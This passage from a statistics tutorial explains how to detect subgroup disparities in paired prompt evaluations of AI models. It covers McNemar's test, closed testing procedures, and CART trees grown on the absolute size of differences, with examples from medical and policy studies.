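Suppose an evaluator sends prompt pairs on medical and legal questions in Hindi and English, and McNemar's test gives these p-values:

| Subgroup | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1. Medical questions in Hindi | 0.004 |
| 2. Legal questions in Hindi | 0.020 |
| 3. Medical questions in English | 0.030 |
| 4. Legal questions in English | 0.300 |

Testing each hypothesis at 0.05 without correction would give three claims. Holm's method compares 0.004 with 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and rejects $H_1$. It then compares 0.020 with 0.05/3 = 0.0167 and stops because 0.020 is larger, so the evaluator can claim a disparity only for medical questions in Hindi.

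All four local tests give a combined p-value of 0.016 or less for every intersection that includes subgroup 1, so the table shows only the full intersection and the larger sets without subgroup 1.

| Subgroups in the intersection | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher | Truncated product (τ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
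| 2, 3 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 2, 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 3, 4 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

To make a claim about legal questions in Hindi (subgroup 2), we must reject every intersection that includes subgroup 2. Bonferroni's test does not reject the intersection for {2, 3, 4}, because 3 × 0.020 = 0.060 is above the threshold. Simes' test also uses the next p-value, 0.030, and 3 × 0.030/2 = 0.045 is just below the threshold. Closed testing with Simes' test therefore rejects $H_2$, with an adjusted p-value of 0.045.

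Medical questions in English have a p-value of 0.030, which would be significant in a single planned test. But to reject $H_3$, the evaluator must also reject the hypothesis that neither English subgroup (3 or 4) has a disparity. The Simes p-value for that hypothesis is min(2 × 0.030, 0.300) = 0.060, so the evaluator cannot reject $H_3$ at the 5% level. Fisher's test and the truncated product lead to the same two claims as Simes' test, although Fisher's p-value for the English pair, 0.051, is just above 0.05.

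The evaluator may use different local tests for different intersections, but must choose them, the cutoff τ and any weights before seeing the results. The proof relies on a local test for $H_T$ that makes a false rejection at most 5% of the time. Trying several tests to gain a third claim, and keeping the most favourable one, raises that error rate. For two independent subgroups with no disparity, choosing between Bonferroni's and Fisher's tests after seeing the results raises the probability of rejecting their intersection from 5% to 6.4%.

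### Shortcuts

The number of intersection hypotheses doubles with each added subgroup. A computer can easily handle ten or even twenty subgroups, but 44 subgroups have about 17.6 trillion intersections. *graphMTP* (2026), which describes software for planning clinical trials, notes that the direct calculation becomes cumbersome.

Most of this work is unnecessary when the local test treats all subgroups of an intersection alike and when lowering a p-value can never undo a rejection. *FACT* (2018) builds a fast algorithm on conditions of this kind. Among the intersections of k subgroups that include subgroup i, the hardest to reject combines subgroup i with the k − 1 other subgroups that have the largest p-values. If the test rejects that intersection, it also rejects all the others of size k that include subgroup i. The evaluator therefore needs at most one test for each subgroup and each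 size, which is 44² = 1,936 tests for 44 subgroups.

Hommel's method can be even faster. Let h be the size of the largest intersection that Simes' test fails to reject. Closed testing then rejects exactly the subgroups with p-values at or below α/h, or all of them if Simes' test rejects every intersection. In the example, Simes' test fails to reject {3, 4} but rejects every larger intersection, so h = 2 and the threshold is 0.025. Closed testing therefore rejects the subgroups with p-values of 0.004 and 0.020, but not the one with 0.030. Hemerik describes an algorithm by Meijer and colleagues that finds h in time proportional to the number of p-values, once they are sorted. The free R package hommel implements it.

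Holm's method is also a shortcut. When it reaches the jth smallest p-value, any intersection that contains an earlier subgroup has already been rejected because of that subgroup's small p-value. The largest remaining intersection contains G − j + 1 subgroups, so the method divides α by that number. The gain over a Bonferroni correction can be small. In Hemerik's example with 279 possible predictors of house prices, Bonferroni's correction gave 36 rejections. Holm's method then raised the threshold from 0.000179 to 0.000206, but the next p-value was 0.000243, so there were no further rejections.

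Some Bayesian tests need no search through the intersections. In *Doublethink*, Fryer, Arning and Wilson (2025) studied tests that reject a hypothesis when the odds against it, given the data and some prior assumptions, exceed a fixed threshold. An intersection hypothesis is true only if all its members are true, so the odds against it are at least as high as the odds against any one of them. If the test rejects $H_1$, it therefore also rejects every intersection that includes subgroup 1. The familywise error rate that a given threshold produces is difficult to find, so Fryer and colleagues derived a large-sample approximation.

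### Trees and pooled tests

The four subgroups in the example could be the leaves of a tree that first splits the prompts by language and then by topic. The root contains all prompts, and the two inner nodes contain the Hindi prompts and the English prompts. The paired null hypothesis for the Hindi node states that the two versions of each Hindi prompt have the same distribution of outcomes. This is true exactly when it is true for every medical prompt in Hindi and every legal prompt in Hindi, so

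$$H_{\text{Hindi}} = H_1 \cap H_2.$$

An inner node's null hypothesis is the intersection of its leaves' null hypotheses, so closed testing already includes it. The evaluator can therefore make claims about whole branches, such as "Hindi prompts show a disparity", without further correction. This would not be true of the weaker, marginal null hypotheses, because opposite disparities in two leaves could cancel out at the node.

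Sometimes the evaluator can make a claim about a branch but not about any of its leaves. Suppose three subgroups have p-values of 0.030, 0.033 and 0.900. Simes' test gives 0.0495 for all three together and 0.033 for the two with small p-values, so closed testing rejects the intersection of those two. But the test gives at least 0.060 when either is combined with the subgroup at 0.900, so the evaluator cannot say which of the two has the disparity. If those two subgroups are the two leaves of the Hindi branch, the evaluator can report a disparity for Hindi prompts but not for a specific topic.

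To test an intersection of leaves, the evaluator can also pool their discordant pairs and run a single McNemar's test instead of combining the leaves' p-values. If the intersection hypothesis is true, each pair is like a fair coin toss, whichever leaf it comes from. Suppose two leaves have four discordant pairs each, and version A fails in all eight. Each leaf has a one-sided p-value of 0.0625. Combining these gives 0.125 with Bonferroni's test, 0.0625 with Simes' test and 0.026 with Fisher's, while pooling the pairs gives 1/256 = 0.004. Pooling works badly when the leaves have opposite disparities, since six failures of A in one leaf and six failures of B in the other would add up to an even split.

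### Testing from the root down

Closed testing can run from the top down. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) describes it as starting with the intersection of all null hypotheses and testing another hypothesis only after rejecting every hypothesis that implies it. An evaluator with a tree of groups might follow a similar procedure but test only the nodes. The evaluator tests the root at the 5% level, continues to its branches if the test rejects, and stops along any branch where a test does not reject.

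In the example, root-down testing requires rejecting the root, the English node and the leaf itself before making a claim about medical questions in English. Closed testing requires eight rejections, including intersections such as {2, 3} that combine leaves from different branches and are not nodes of the tree.

Those additional intersections are needed for strong control. Suppose subgroups 1 and 4 have such large disparities that the tests of the root and both language nodes almost always reject. Subgroups 2 and 3 have no disparity, but the root-down procedure tests each at the 5% level, so the probability of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. In closed testing, either false claim would require rejecting $H_{\{2,3\}}$, which happens at most 5% of the time.

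The stopping rule alone therefore gives only weak control, like the overall test in the example of 50 subgroups. After a correct rejection at the root, it no longer protects the unaffected branches below from false claims. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (Bowers, Kim and Chen, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated tree in which only one of the root's four branches contained real effects. The unadjusted procedure made at least one false claim in 14.7% of simulations, close to the 14.3% expected from testing three unaffected branches independently at the 5% level.

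Bowers and colleagues study policy experiments in which the leaves are blocks of participants, such as students in one year group at one college. In another simulation, they used 44 blocks of 50 students, based on a support programme at five community colleges in Detroit. Nine blocks, all in the same college, had a moderate effect. Root-down testing found at least one of these blocks in 34.0% of simulations, compared with 8.5% for Hommel's method. Root-down testing could pool 450 students in its test of the affected college, while Hommel's method started from 44 tests of 50 students each and corrected for all of them.

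However, the 34.0% comes from the version that tests every node at the full 5% level. That version made a false claim about a block in 3.8% of simulations, and a false claim about any block, year group or college in 7.7%. To restore strong control, Bowers and colleagues proposed stricter levels for parts of the tree where many unaffected nodes are likely to be tested. One form of this adjustment is meant to work wherever the effects are. It lowered the detection rate to 7.8%, slightly below that of Hommel's method.

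A correction published in August 2026 states that the levels in this simulation were still too lenient. It also withdraws the claim that root-down testing detected more blocks than Hommel's method in 25 real education trials. The original count was 42 blocks against 34, but at most 33 of the 42 would remain significant at properly adjusted levels. A theorem that allowed less strict levels once some branches had dropped out was also false, because a counterexample had a familywise error rate of 6.3%. The proof for the remaining adjustment depends on a condition that the tests have not yet been shown to meet.

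Most of the apparent advantage in finding individual blocks therefore seems to come from the weaker guarantee. Root-down testing may still be useful for choosing subgroups to examine with new prompts, because the new data can reveal false positives. Pooling data does help with claims about whole branches, but closed testing can also pool data in its local tests. How much power this would add in a safety evaluation is unknown, because the evaluator would still have to reject every larger intersection.

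### What the admissibility theorem proves

The failed attempts to improve on Hommel's method leave open the question of whether an entirely different procedure could do better than closed testing. Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) answered a precise version of this question in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*. One procedure uniformly improves another if it gives the same guarantee, always allows at least the same claims, and in some situation has a positive probability of allowing more. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure uniformly improves it.

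Their result covers procedures that state, for each set of subgroups, a minimum number of real disparities, with a probability of at least 1 − α that all these statements are correct. Strong control of the familywise error rate is a special case. They require the statements for different sets to be logically consistent, and they require that adding more subgroups to the family never strengthens a statement about the existing ones. Under these conditions they proved two things:

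- For every such procedure, there is a closed testing procedure that is equivalent to it or uniformly improves it.
- A closed testing procedure is admissible if and only if all its local tests are admissible.

Closed testing improves some procedures, including the ordinary Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with α/G. Using Bonferroni's test as the local test gives Holm's method, which rejects every hypothesis the ordinary correction rejects and sometimes others.

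The second statement applies to procedures defined for families of every size. For one fixed family of subgroups, a uniform improvement can exist even when every local test is admissible, and Goeman and colleagues leave the general relationship as an open problem. Admissibility also depends on which claims count. For claims about individual subgroups, Sonnemann and Finner showed in 1988 that every admissible procedure is a closed testing procedure. Romano and colleagues added in 2011 that the procedure must have a consonant form, in which rejecting an intersection always leads to rejecting at least one of its members. Closed testing is consonant with Bonferroni's test but not with Simes' test, as the example with p-values of 0.030, 0.033 and 0.900 shows, so an evaluator interested only in individual subgroups may be able to improve on the Simes version. Goeman and colleagues proved that a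 closed testing procedure is admissible for these claims if its local tests are both consonant and admissible.

None of these results identifies the best local test. Bonferroni's and Fisher's tests each detect patterns that the other misses, so neither uniformly improves the other. Admissibility is also not always desirable in practice. Suppose an evaluator plans a one-sided McNemar's test of whether version A fails more often, and finds five discordant pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test rejects only when A fails in all five, which happens 3.1% of the time under the null hypothesis. The evaluator could uniformly improve the test by also rejecting in a randomly chosen 12% of the cases where A fails in exactly four, raising the error rate to exactly 5%. But few readers would accept a claim of unequal treatment that depended on a random draw.

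## Growing the tree on the size of differences while hiding their direction

An evaluator who searches the outcomes to find subgroups needs a safeguard beyond closed testing. The method of Hsu and colleagues provides one by separating the size of the difference between the two outcomes in each matched pair from its direction. A decision tree uses the size to form the subgroups, and the tests use the direction only after the subgroups are formed.

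### How CART chooses a split

CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, divides cases by one attribute at a time. At each node, the program considers every permitted division into two branches and chooses the one with the largest value of

$$T^2 = \frac{ab}{N}\left(\bar{Y}_L - \bar{Y}_R\right)^2.$$

Here a and b are the numbers of cases in the left and right branches, N is their sum, and the bars denote average outcomes. The split reduces the squared deviations from the average by $T^2$. Trees for pass/fail outcomes often use a measure called Gini impurity instead. *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that the reduction in Gini impurity is $2T^2/N$, so both measures select the same split.

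Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompt pairs are discordant, and we want the tree to predict which ones. Of the 200 Hindi pairs, 40 are discordant (20%), compared with 60 of the 800 others (7.5%). Splitting by language gives $T^2$ = 160 × 0.125² = 2.5. If 60 of 500 medical pairs and 40 of 500 legal pairs are discordant, splitting by topic gives 250 × 0.04² = 0.4. CART therefore splits by language first, then treats each branch as a new node and repeats the search.

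The program stops splitting when the branches become too small, when the tree reaches a maximum depth, or when no split improves the fit enough. By default, rpart, the R package used in the studies below, requires a split to remove at least 1% of the sum of squared deviations in the whole data set. That sum is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90 in the example, so the language split removes 2.8% and qualifies, while the topic split removes 0.4% and would not.

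### Why signed outcomes cannot form the leaves and test them

For prompt pair i, let $Y_i = A_i - B_i$. With pass/fail outcomes, $Y_i$ is 1 if only version A fails, −1 if only version B fails, and 0 otherwise. The average of Y in a leaf is the gap in failure rates between the two versions. If the tree were grown on Y, CART would search for the leaves in which these gaps differ most, whether the differences are real or due to chance.

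Even a single split has many candidates. Seven languages can form two groups in 63 ways. Ten numerical attributes, 400 cases and a minimum of 20 cases per branch allow up to 3,610 first splits. A test that treats the winning leaves as if the evaluator had planned them does not account for the other candidates. Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) warn in *Tree-Values* that such a test does not keep its stated error rate.

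Johnson, Cao and Kang (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Detecting Heterogeneous Treatment Effect with Instrumental Variables*, which adapts the method of Hsu and colleagues to experiments where a lottery influences but doesn't fully determine who receives a treatment. They simulated 2,000 trees with no treatment effect anywhere and tested the first leaf of each. Small p-values appeared too often in trees grown on signed differences, but in trees grown on absolute differences, |Y|, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when the null hypothesis is true.

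### Separating size from direction

The method has four steps:

1. Calculate Y for every pair, but give the tree program only |Y| and the attributes.
2. Grow a tree that predicts |Y| from the attributes.
3. Fix the leaves, restore the signs, and calculate a p-value for each leaf.
4. Run closed testing on the leaves.

With pass/fail outcomes, |Y| is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 otherwise. The tree therefore searches for subgroups where the two versions often disagree, without information on which version failed. McNemar's test then checks whether the failures in each leaf fall mostly on one version.

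Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, write the two parts of the difference as a sign L and a size W. When a coin toss decides who in a pair receives the treatment, and the treatment has no effect,

$$P(L = 1 \mid W) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every pair whose outcomes differ. A large difference is as likely to be positive as a small one, so choosing pairs by size does not favour either sign.

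This leaves the evaluator free to revise the tree before restoring the signs. Lee, Small and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Effect Modification in an Observational Study of Surgical Mortality*, point out that a surgeon could regroup the operations in their tree, or request a new tree with finer categories, without weakening the guarantee. An evaluator could similarly merge two leaves that make little sense apart, or require a split by language. Johnson and colleagues pruned their tree until it was easy to interpret. The guarantee holds through all of these changes as long as nobody making them has seen the signs.

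In the earthquake study, the tree used two of the six attributes and reduced 360 types of people to three groups: people with income from work before the earthquake, men without it, and women without it. The average rank of |Y|, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 in the first group, 0.45 in the second and 0.32 in the third. Assuming no hidden bias, closed testing found an effect in all three.

While growing the tree, Hsu and colleagues had to set aside 128 of their 2,106 pairs because the two people in each differed on at least one of the six attributes. They then re-paired these people to match on sex and prior income. Prompt pairs don't have this problem, since the two versions of a request share every attribute that can define a subgroup.

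### Why the tree does not disturb the unaffected pairs

The proof is simple if the treatment affects nobody. Reversing the coin toss in a pair changes the sign of Y but not |Y|. With I pairs, all $2^I$ possible results of the coin tosses therefore give the same tree, so the leaves can be treated as fixed in advance.

But if some people are affected, a coin toss can also change |Y|. Suppose one patient survives in any hospital and the other dies only in a conventional one. If the second patient goes to the conventional hospital, one of them dies and |Y| is 1. If they swap hospitals, both survive and |Y| is 0. Different coin tosses can then produce different trees, and so different null hypotheses. The probability of falsely rejecting a leaf has no obvious meaning when most coin tosses would not have produced that leaf.

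Hsu and colleagues resolve this in their Proposition 5. Let N be the set of unaffected pairs and E the set of affected pairs. Let h be the union of all leaves that contain only unaffected pairs. The evaluator doesn't know any of these sets, but the argument does not require it:

1. For each pair in N, |Y| is the same whichever way the coin fell.
2. The tree therefore depends only on the attributes, the fixed sizes in N, and the full data from E, including the coin tosses there.
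3. The coin tosses in N are independent of those in E. Learning everything that determined the tree thus leaves each toss in N at 1/2.
4. Since h contains only pairs from N, a test on h has its usual null distribution, given the tree.

The third step most needs checking in practice. If the tosses in E carried information about those in N, the tree could carry it too, and the signs in an unaffected leaf would then no longer be fair given the tree. For prompts, this can happen when an affected and an unaffected request share a template or are translations of the same original.

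Proposition 8 adds closed testing, which can make a false claim only if it rejects the intersection hypothesis for all the unaffected leaves together. This is a hypothesis about h, so by Proposition 5 its test falsely rejects it with probability at most α, given the tree. Closed testing therefore keeps strong control for every tree the data could have produced, even though the hypotheses depend on the data.

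The leaves share no pairs, and given the tree, the signs in different unaffected leaves are independent. The evaluator can therefore test the intersection hypotheses with Fisher's test or the truncated product. A leaf counts as unaffected only if the treatment affected no pair in it, so rejecting a leaf is evidence that the treatment affected someone in it, not necessarily everyone.

### Simulations of the whole procedure

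Hsu and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with 2,000 pairs and six binary attributes, of which at most two mattered. They ran each of 21 scenarios 5,000 times. In the 15 scenarios where a false claim was possible, the familywise error rate ranged from 4.0% to 5.5% when they assumed no hidden bias. With 5,000 repetitions, a result of 5.5% is consistent with a true rate of 5%.

The simulation built each tree from only 1,000 of the 2,000 pairs and sorted the other 1,000 into the leaves by their attributes, so half of the test data had no influence on the tree. This is a less demanding check than building the tree from every pair. The simulation also gives little information about power in a safety evaluation, because its outcomes were normally distributed instead of being rare failures, and its average effect was half a standard deviation, which any reasonable test will detect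 with 2,000 pairs.

The tree can form poor groups when differences in noise mask differences in effect. In one scenario, the average effect was 0.75 for half of the pairs and 0.25 for the rest, with the same amount of noise in both halves. Only 181 of the 5,000 trees failed to split. Hsu and colleagues then kept the effects but lowered the noise variance from 1 to 2/3 in the strongly affected half and raised it to 4/3 in the other. This time, 4,074 trees failed to split, because the change in noise nearly equalized the average of |Y| in the two halves. With equal noise, that average is 1.01 in the strongly affected half and 0.82 in the other, but with unequal noise it is 0.91 and 0.94.

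When there was no effect but one attribute changed the amount of noise, all 5,000 trees split. The familywise error rate was still 4.9%, so growing the tree on noise did not cause additional false claims, though it wasted splits on groups with no effect.

### Five groups of surgical patients

Lee and colleagues applied the method to pass/fail outcomes in a study of 23,715 pairs of Medicare patients in three American states. Both patients in a pair had the same type of operation, one at a hospital recognised for superior nursing (a magnet hospital) and the other at a conventional hospital. The outcome was death within 30 days.

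CART received 26 groups of surgical procedures and four yes/no attributes: age over 75, congestive heart failure, emergency admission and chronic lung disease. The tree it produced had five leaves and used neither age nor lung disease. The odds ratio in the table is the number of discordant pairs in which the conventional hospital's patient died, divided by the number in which the magnet hospital's patient died.

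| Leaf | Pairs | Discordant | Deaths, magnet | Deaths, conventional | Odds ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No heart failure, simpler surgery | 10,127 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.41 | 0.008 |
| 2. No heart failure, riskier surgery, not an emergency | 5,636 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.53 | below 0.001 |
| 3. No heart failure, riskier surgery, emergency | 2,943 | 16.6% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 1.09 | 0.195 |
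| 4. Heart failure, simpler surgery | 2,086 | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1.28 | 0.039 |
| 5. Heart failure, riskier surgery | 2,923 | 26.0% | 16.5% | 18.6% | 1.18 | 0.013 |

Five leaves have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 intersection hypotheses. Lee and colleagues tested them with the truncated product and a cutoff of 0.10. Closed testing rejected leaves 1, 2 and 5. Leaf 4 has a p-value below 0.05, but claiming an effect there also requires rejecting the hypothesis that neither leaf 3 nor leaf 4 has one. Only the p-value of leaf 4 is below the cutoff, so the product W is 0.039, and the formula for the truncated product gives

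$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.039 + 0.1^2 = 0.080.$$

Holm's method leads to the same three claims, so they did not depend on the choice of local test. However, patients do not choose hospitals at random, and the three claims depend on the assumption that the paired patients had no hidden differences.

The tree mainly separated patients by their risk of dying. Leaf 5 has the highest percentage of discordant pairs, 26.0%, but an odds ratio of only 1.18. The two leaves with the lowest percentages (1 and 2) have the highest odds ratios. Leaf 5 also has the largest gap in death rates, but that gap is 2.1 percentage points and contributes almost nothing to the leaf's discordance. Two very ill patients often have different outcomes even when their hospitals are equally good.

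### A signed tree that caused no extra false claims

Hiding the signs discards information, and one simulation by Johnson and colleagues seems to suggest that closed testing would still work if the signs were left visible. They gave one of four groups a strong effect and the other three none, then ran the whole procedure 2,000 times with each kind of tree. The familywise error rate was 2.8% whether |Y| or signed Y formed the tree.

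Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the strong effect, which produced the same upper splits in both kinds of tree. Their local tests probably helped too, because each pooled all the pairs in an intersection. Once the tree has separated the affected group, the remaining leaves together contain the same unaffected pairs however the tree divides them, so the test of their intersection is valid even if chance patterns in the signs determined the divisions.

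This protection disappears with a different local test. Suppose ten unaffected languages have independent p-values, and a signed tree puts the language with the smallest p-value in one leaf and the other nine in a second. Bonferroni's test rejects the intersection of the two leaves if either has a p-value of 0.025 or less. The isolated language has a p-value that small 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% of the time, and closed testing then makes a false claim about it.

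Pooling does not fully solve the problem either. When the real effect is weaker, chance can determine which unaffected pairs share a leaf with affected ones, so the set of pairs in the pooled test also depends on the signs. Johnson and colleagues stress that only the tree grown on |Y| has a guarantee.

### From patients to prompt pairs

A model answers both versions of a prompt, whereas a patient has an operation at only one hospital and nobody observes what would have happened at the other. Because the change to the prompt, such as a mental health disclosure, is not randomly assigned, the random signs of the differences must come from the random sampling of responses.

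Suppose that the null hypothesis is true for a prompt, so that both versions have the same distribution of outcomes, f. If the model generates the two responses independently, then for any outcomes a and b,

$$P(A_i = a, B_i = b) = f(a)f(b) = P(A_i = b, B_i = a).$$

As in the sign-flip test, a nonzero $Y_i$ is therefore positive with probability 1/2, whatever its size.

The rest of the proof carries over with these signs in place of the coin tosses. N becomes the set of prompts for which the two versions have the same distribution, and E the set of all other prompts. The tree depends on the sizes of the differences in N and the full data in E. If responses to different prompts are independent, the signs in N remain fair given the tree. Hsu and colleagues did not prove this version, and no published safety evaluation appears to have used the full procedure.

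The responses have to be random. If a model always gives the same response to the same text, the two versions must have identical outcomes under the null hypothesis, and a single discordant pair disproves it. Almost any edit to a prompt will change the outcome for some request in a large suite, so rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct but of little use. Evaluators should therefore keep random sampling on, preferably with the settings that users get.

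Each version also needs its own conversation, because the first response could otherwise influence the second. For pass/fail outcomes, the two responses in a pair do not strictly need to be independent, because equal failure rates alone make the two kinds of discordant pair equally likely. The pairs must still be independent of each other.

### Graded scores with equal averages

The guarantee covers the hypothesis of equal distributions, and it can fail for the weaker hypothesis of equal averages. Suppose a judge scores harm from 0 to 10. Version B always scores 1, while version A scores 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Both versions average 1, so the difference Y averages zero, but Y is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1.

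In this case |Y| doesn't hide the direction at all, because every large difference is positive. For both possible values,

$$|Y| = 1.8 + 0.8Y.$$

|Y| is just a rescaled version of Y, so CART grows exactly the same tree from either one. A leaf with an unusually large average |Y| also has an unusually large average Y.

With ten languages of 100 pairs each, the language with the most scores of 10 would have about 15 of them, although the expected number is 10. If the tree isolates that language, version A will appear about half a point more harmful there, even though the two versions' true averages are equal in every language. Testing that gap as if the evaluator had chosen the language in advance would repeat the original problem.

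This does not contradict Proposition 8, because the two versions have different distributions and rejecting the null hypothesis of equal distributions is correct. But it would be wrong to report that version A is more harmful on average. *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* (Luschei and Brannath, 2026) describes a related failure. When effects in different parts of a trial's population cancel out, a common way of adjusting the tests no longer controls the familywise error rate.

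Johnson and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a proof that, in large samples, their test is also valid for the hypothesis of a zero average effect, and expect the familywise guarantee to extend to it. But a test that is valid for fixed groups can still fail when the choice of groups carries information about the signs of the differences, as it does in this example. An evaluator who wants to make claims about averages could instead set a threshold in advance, such as a score of 5, and count every response above it as a failure. Version A would then fail 10% of the time and version B never, a real difference in how often they give dangerous responses.

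### Borderline prompts and missed disparities

With pass/fail outcomes, equal failure rates do imply equal distributions, so the previous problem does not arise. The difficulty is whether the tree can find the disparities. If the versions fail independently at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, with average m and gap d, the probability of a discordant pair is

$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = 2m(1-m) + \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

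The first term depends only on how often the model fails overall. The disparity enters only through the second term, which is small even for large gaps. If version A fails 25% of the time and version B 5%, 27.5% of pairs are discordant, compared with 25.5% if both fail 15% of the time. A 20-point disparity therefore adds only 2 points of discordance, about as much as raising both failure rates from 15% to 16.5%. Borderline prompts, on which both versions fail half the time, have 50% discordance without any disparity.

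Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompt pairs on each of three topics with these failure rates. On average, separating the borderline topic from the other two removes about 5.4% of the squared deviations, well above rpart's 1% minimum. Separating the topic with the disparity from the 15% topic then removes only about 0.03%, so the tree stops and leaves the disparity in a leaf of 2,000 pairs, half of them unaffected.

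McNemar's test would still easily reject the null hypothesis for this leaf, because A alone would fail in about 365 of 530 discordant pairs. But the evaluator could not tell which of the two topics has the disparity. The test could miss a weaker disparity, or one in a smaller topic, because the leaf mixes the topics.

Hsu and colleagues give a reason to expect large effects to produce large values of |Y|. This follows from a 1977 theorem of Jogdeo if every pair has the same symmetric, single-peaked noise around its effect. Pass/fail outcomes do not meet this condition, because their noise depends on the failure rate.

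Repeated responses can help. If the model answers each version K times and Y is the difference between the shares of failures, the average of $Y^2$ for a prompt is

$$d^2 + \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{K}.$$

The noise shrinks as K grows, while the disparity's contribution stays the same. The tree can use $Y^2$ in place of |Y| because squaring also removes the sign.

| Failure rates, A and B | Average Y², one response each | Average Y², ten responses each |
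|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 25% and 5% | 0.275 | 0.064 |
| 15% and 15% | 0.255 | 0.026 |

With seven or more responses per version, the topic with the disparity has the largest average. However, new prompts usually add more precision than repeats do, so an evaluator has to balance a better search against more powerful tests. Repeats are most useful when the suite contains many borderline prompts.

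Repeats do not help when disparities are equal in size but opposite in direction. In a further simulation by Johnson and colleagues, groups had effects of 0.3, −0.3, 0.7 and −0.7, and the method had low power. Because the tree was grown on the size of differences, it had no basis for separating a positive effect from a negative one of the same size, and the opposite effects cancelled out in the pooled test of all pairs.

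The same could happen if a disclosure raised refusals from 5% to 25% on harmless medical questions and lowered them from 25% to 5% on legal ones. An evaluator who considers this plausible can require a split by topic before restoring the signs. The local tests should then combine two-sided p-values from the leaves instead of pooling the discordant pairs.

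## Other ways to find subgroups: advance lists, split samples and unpaired trees

A tree grown on |Y| needs prompt pairs, and it can miss a disparity that barely changes how often the two versions disagree. Other methods avoid one or both of these limits. They differ mainly in how much of the outcome data the search may use, and a search that uses more needs a stronger safeguard against false alarms afterwards.

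### Subgroups listed in advance

An evaluator who writes down the subgroups before collecting any responses can run closed testing on them directly, but it is difficult to keep the list short. In a suite with 16 policy areas, seven languages and three prompt forms, combining every attribute gives hundreds of small cells. Dividing the suite by one attribute at a time gives only 16 + 7 + 3 = 26 subgroups, which overlap and each contain many more pairs than a single cell.

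Lee, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *A Powerful Approach to the Study of Moderate Effect Modification*, developed the submax method for such lists. It tests each subgroup and the whole sample, then judges the largest result against the joint distribution of all the tests. For pass/fail prompt pairs, suppose subgroup k has $n_k$ discordant pairs and version A fails in $x_k$ of them. The test statistic is

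$$D_k = \frac{2x_k - n_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

If subgroup $k$ has no disparity, $D_k$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The statistics for two subgroups that share $n_{kl}$ discordant pairs have correlation $n_{kl}/\sqrt{n_k n_l}$. When the correlations are high, the tests tend to give false alarms together, so the correction can be milder than Bonferroni's.

The original example compares survival in 470 matched pairs of inactive and active adults, divided by sex, smoking and income, which makes seven tests. The critical value is 2.31, compared with 2.45 for Bonferroni's correction and 1.65 for a single test.

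Closed testing lowers the critical value further for some subgroups. In one analysis, Lee and colleagues allowed for hidden bias that could change a person's odds of being inactive by a factor of 1.4. The statistics were then 1.89 for women and 2.12 for people with higher incomes, both below the critical value of 2.31. The other five statistics were above 2.31, so the only intersections left to test were these two groups together and each group alone. The critical value for the two together is 1.92, and the larger statistic, 2.12, exceeds it. The critical value for each group alone is 1.65, and both statistics exceed it. Closed testing therefore found an effect in every subgroup.

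Most safety suites would gain less from using the joint distribution because their tests are less correlated. Two yes/no attributes that each divide the suite in half produce correlations of 0.5. With seven languages and 16 policy areas of equal size, the correlation between the test for a language and the test for a policy area is only $1/\sqrt{112}$, or about 0.09. The critical value for all 27 tests is then close to Bonferroni's 2.90. Merging values in advance, for example by grouping languages by how much training data they have, would restore some of the gain.

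The bell curve is a poor approximation in small subgroups, but the evaluator can apply the sign-flip test to the largest statistic instead. For an intersection hypothesis, the test uses only the pairs in the subgroups that hypothesis covers.

Submax can be more powerful than the tree grown on |Y|. Lee and colleagues simulated 2,016 pairs with five yes/no attributes. Only one attribute changed the size of the effect, which was 0.6 standard deviations in one half of the sample and 0.4 in the other. Allowing for hidden bias of up to a factor of 2.8, submax detected an effect in 95.9% of simulations, the tree method in 65.8%, and a single test of all pairs in 53.5%. When the effect was 0.5 everywhere, the tree usually left the sample whole and detected the effect in 60.1% of simulations, compared with 45.8% for submax. Without an allowance for hidden bias, every method always detected the effect,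 so these simulations don't show which would do better on a test suite with few failures.

The main weakness of submax is that it dilutes disparities confined to a combination of attributes. Suppose a disparity affects only medical questions in Hindi and would give a statistic of 6 if tested alone. If all combinations of language and policy area have equally many discordant pairs, the expected statistic is 6/√16 = 1.5 for all Hindi prompts and 6/√7 = 2.3 for all medical ones, both below the threshold of 2.90. The evaluator can add a few suspected combinations to the list of groups to test. Lee and colleagues also suggest adding groups found by a tree. This doesn't add false alarms if the tree is grown on |Y|, because the signs in unaffected pairs are still equally likely to be positive or negative.

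### Searching one part of the data and testing the other

If the search and the tests use different data, the search can use the outcomes in full. The evaluator grows a tree on the signed differences in one part of the suite, fixes its leaves, and runs closed testing on the other part. This tree can find a disparity hidden among borderline prompts and separate two disparities that run in opposite directions.

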